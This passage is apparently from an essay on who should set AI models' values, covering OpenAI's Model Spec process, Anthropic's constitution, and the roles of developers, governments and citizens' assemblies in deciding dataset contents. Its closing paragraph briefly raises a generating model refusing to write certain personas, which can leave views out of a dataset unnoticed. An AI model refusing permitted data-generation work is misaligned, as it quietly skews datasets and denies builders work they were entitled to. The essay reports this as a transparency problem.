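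OpenAI turned the largest disagreements into proposals for changing the Spec, partly by hand and partly with a reasoning model. Its internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest for reasons of principle or feasibility. They were less willing to change rules that rank higher in the Spec's hierarchy, especially platform-wide ones. OpenAI didn't ask the participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant.

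There are good reasons for such a review. Someone judging one persuasive political message may see no harm in it, while the company has to consider what happens if a customer sends out a million of them. But when the company picks the questions, interprets the answers and makes the final decision, the public can only advise. OpenAI acknowledges that so much automation may not provide enough legitimacy.

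### The companies' current rules

The Model Spec has become more explicit about OpenAI's authority. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised it around five values, including minimising harm (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model within both sets of boundaries. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice.

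OpenAI had already promised, in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), freedom to explore, debate and create without arbitrary restrictions, along with guardrails against real harm. Both aims apply when a user asks for a speech in the baker's voice. One reader could conclude that the model should write the speech because the baker's opinion is on the opinion spectrum. Another could conclude that it should refuse because the speech would threaten people. A historian's request to explain why the baker holds his view is easier, because the model can explain the view without promoting it.

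Anthropic also writes its own rules. In *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions*, Carlsmith (2026) speaks as one of the employees who helped write the constitution for Claude, the company's AI. Documents like these guide a model's conduct but can't settle what belongs in its training data. For example, a company that never wants its assistant to express contempt could justify deleting the baker's texts, labelling them or training the assistant to answer him.

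### Developers, governments and publics

Developers are in the best position to make these decisions well. They can test whether 20 extremist personas among 1,000 affect the assistant, and they can treat the baker differently as a rater and as a simulated user. The strongest objection is that nobody chose them for the job. Anthropic itself made this point in *Collective Constitutional AI*, writing that a small number of developers mainly set AI models' values and that the public has little opportunity to contribute. The objection applies even more strongly to dataset builders, because their decisions about sources and checks affect every company that uses their personas.

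Elected governments have a better claim to represent the public, and they can impose the same rule on every company. Some already have relevant definitions, such as the UK's definition of extremism. But a government that decides which political views a model may learn about also decides how well the model can explain the views of the government's opponents. The US House of Representatives that shelved petitions against slavery would have been a poor judge of which moral views belonged in a dataset. In the United States, a law might also be unconstitutional. Frazier (2026) argues in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* that regulating the contents of documents that encode a model's values conflicts with the First Amendment's protection of free speech, and a law about the opinions in a training set might conflict with it too.

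Consulting the public avoids leaving the decision to companies or officials. It works best when people judge matters they understand, such as whether an answer about their own religion is fair. The main objection is that a public can be wrong about the people it dislikes, and a larger or more representative sample doesn't correct that. In a country where most people support penalties for leaving a religion, a fair consultation could produce a rule that favours those penalties. Requiring agreement across groups helps only if people who leave the religion count as one of the groups.

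The organisers of a consultation also have a great deal of power, since they choose the participants, the questions, the moderators and the cutoff. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) proposes a citizens' assembly independent of both AI companies and national governments. Her subject is how fast AI should develop, but a similar assembly could consider what datasets should contain. It would reduce the companies' control over the result, though its organisers would still have to decide whether to let an extremist speak and whether his supporters count as a group.

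Dividing the work among a public body, developers, and courts or regulators seems better than giving all of it to one of them. The public body could decide which views should never influence an assistant's rewards, within limits that protect basic rights even from a majority. Developers could then work out how to represent those views safely for testing and description. Courts or regulators could check that companies follow their own published rules, without choosing the opinions themselves.

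Outsiders could judge such an arrangement only if dataset builders published more than they usually do now. Builders could list the values a persona could receive, give examples of profiles a consistency check rejected, and report how often the generating model refused to write for each type of persona. A company that found no extremists in its dataset could then tell whether somebody had decided to exclude them or the model had declined to write them.
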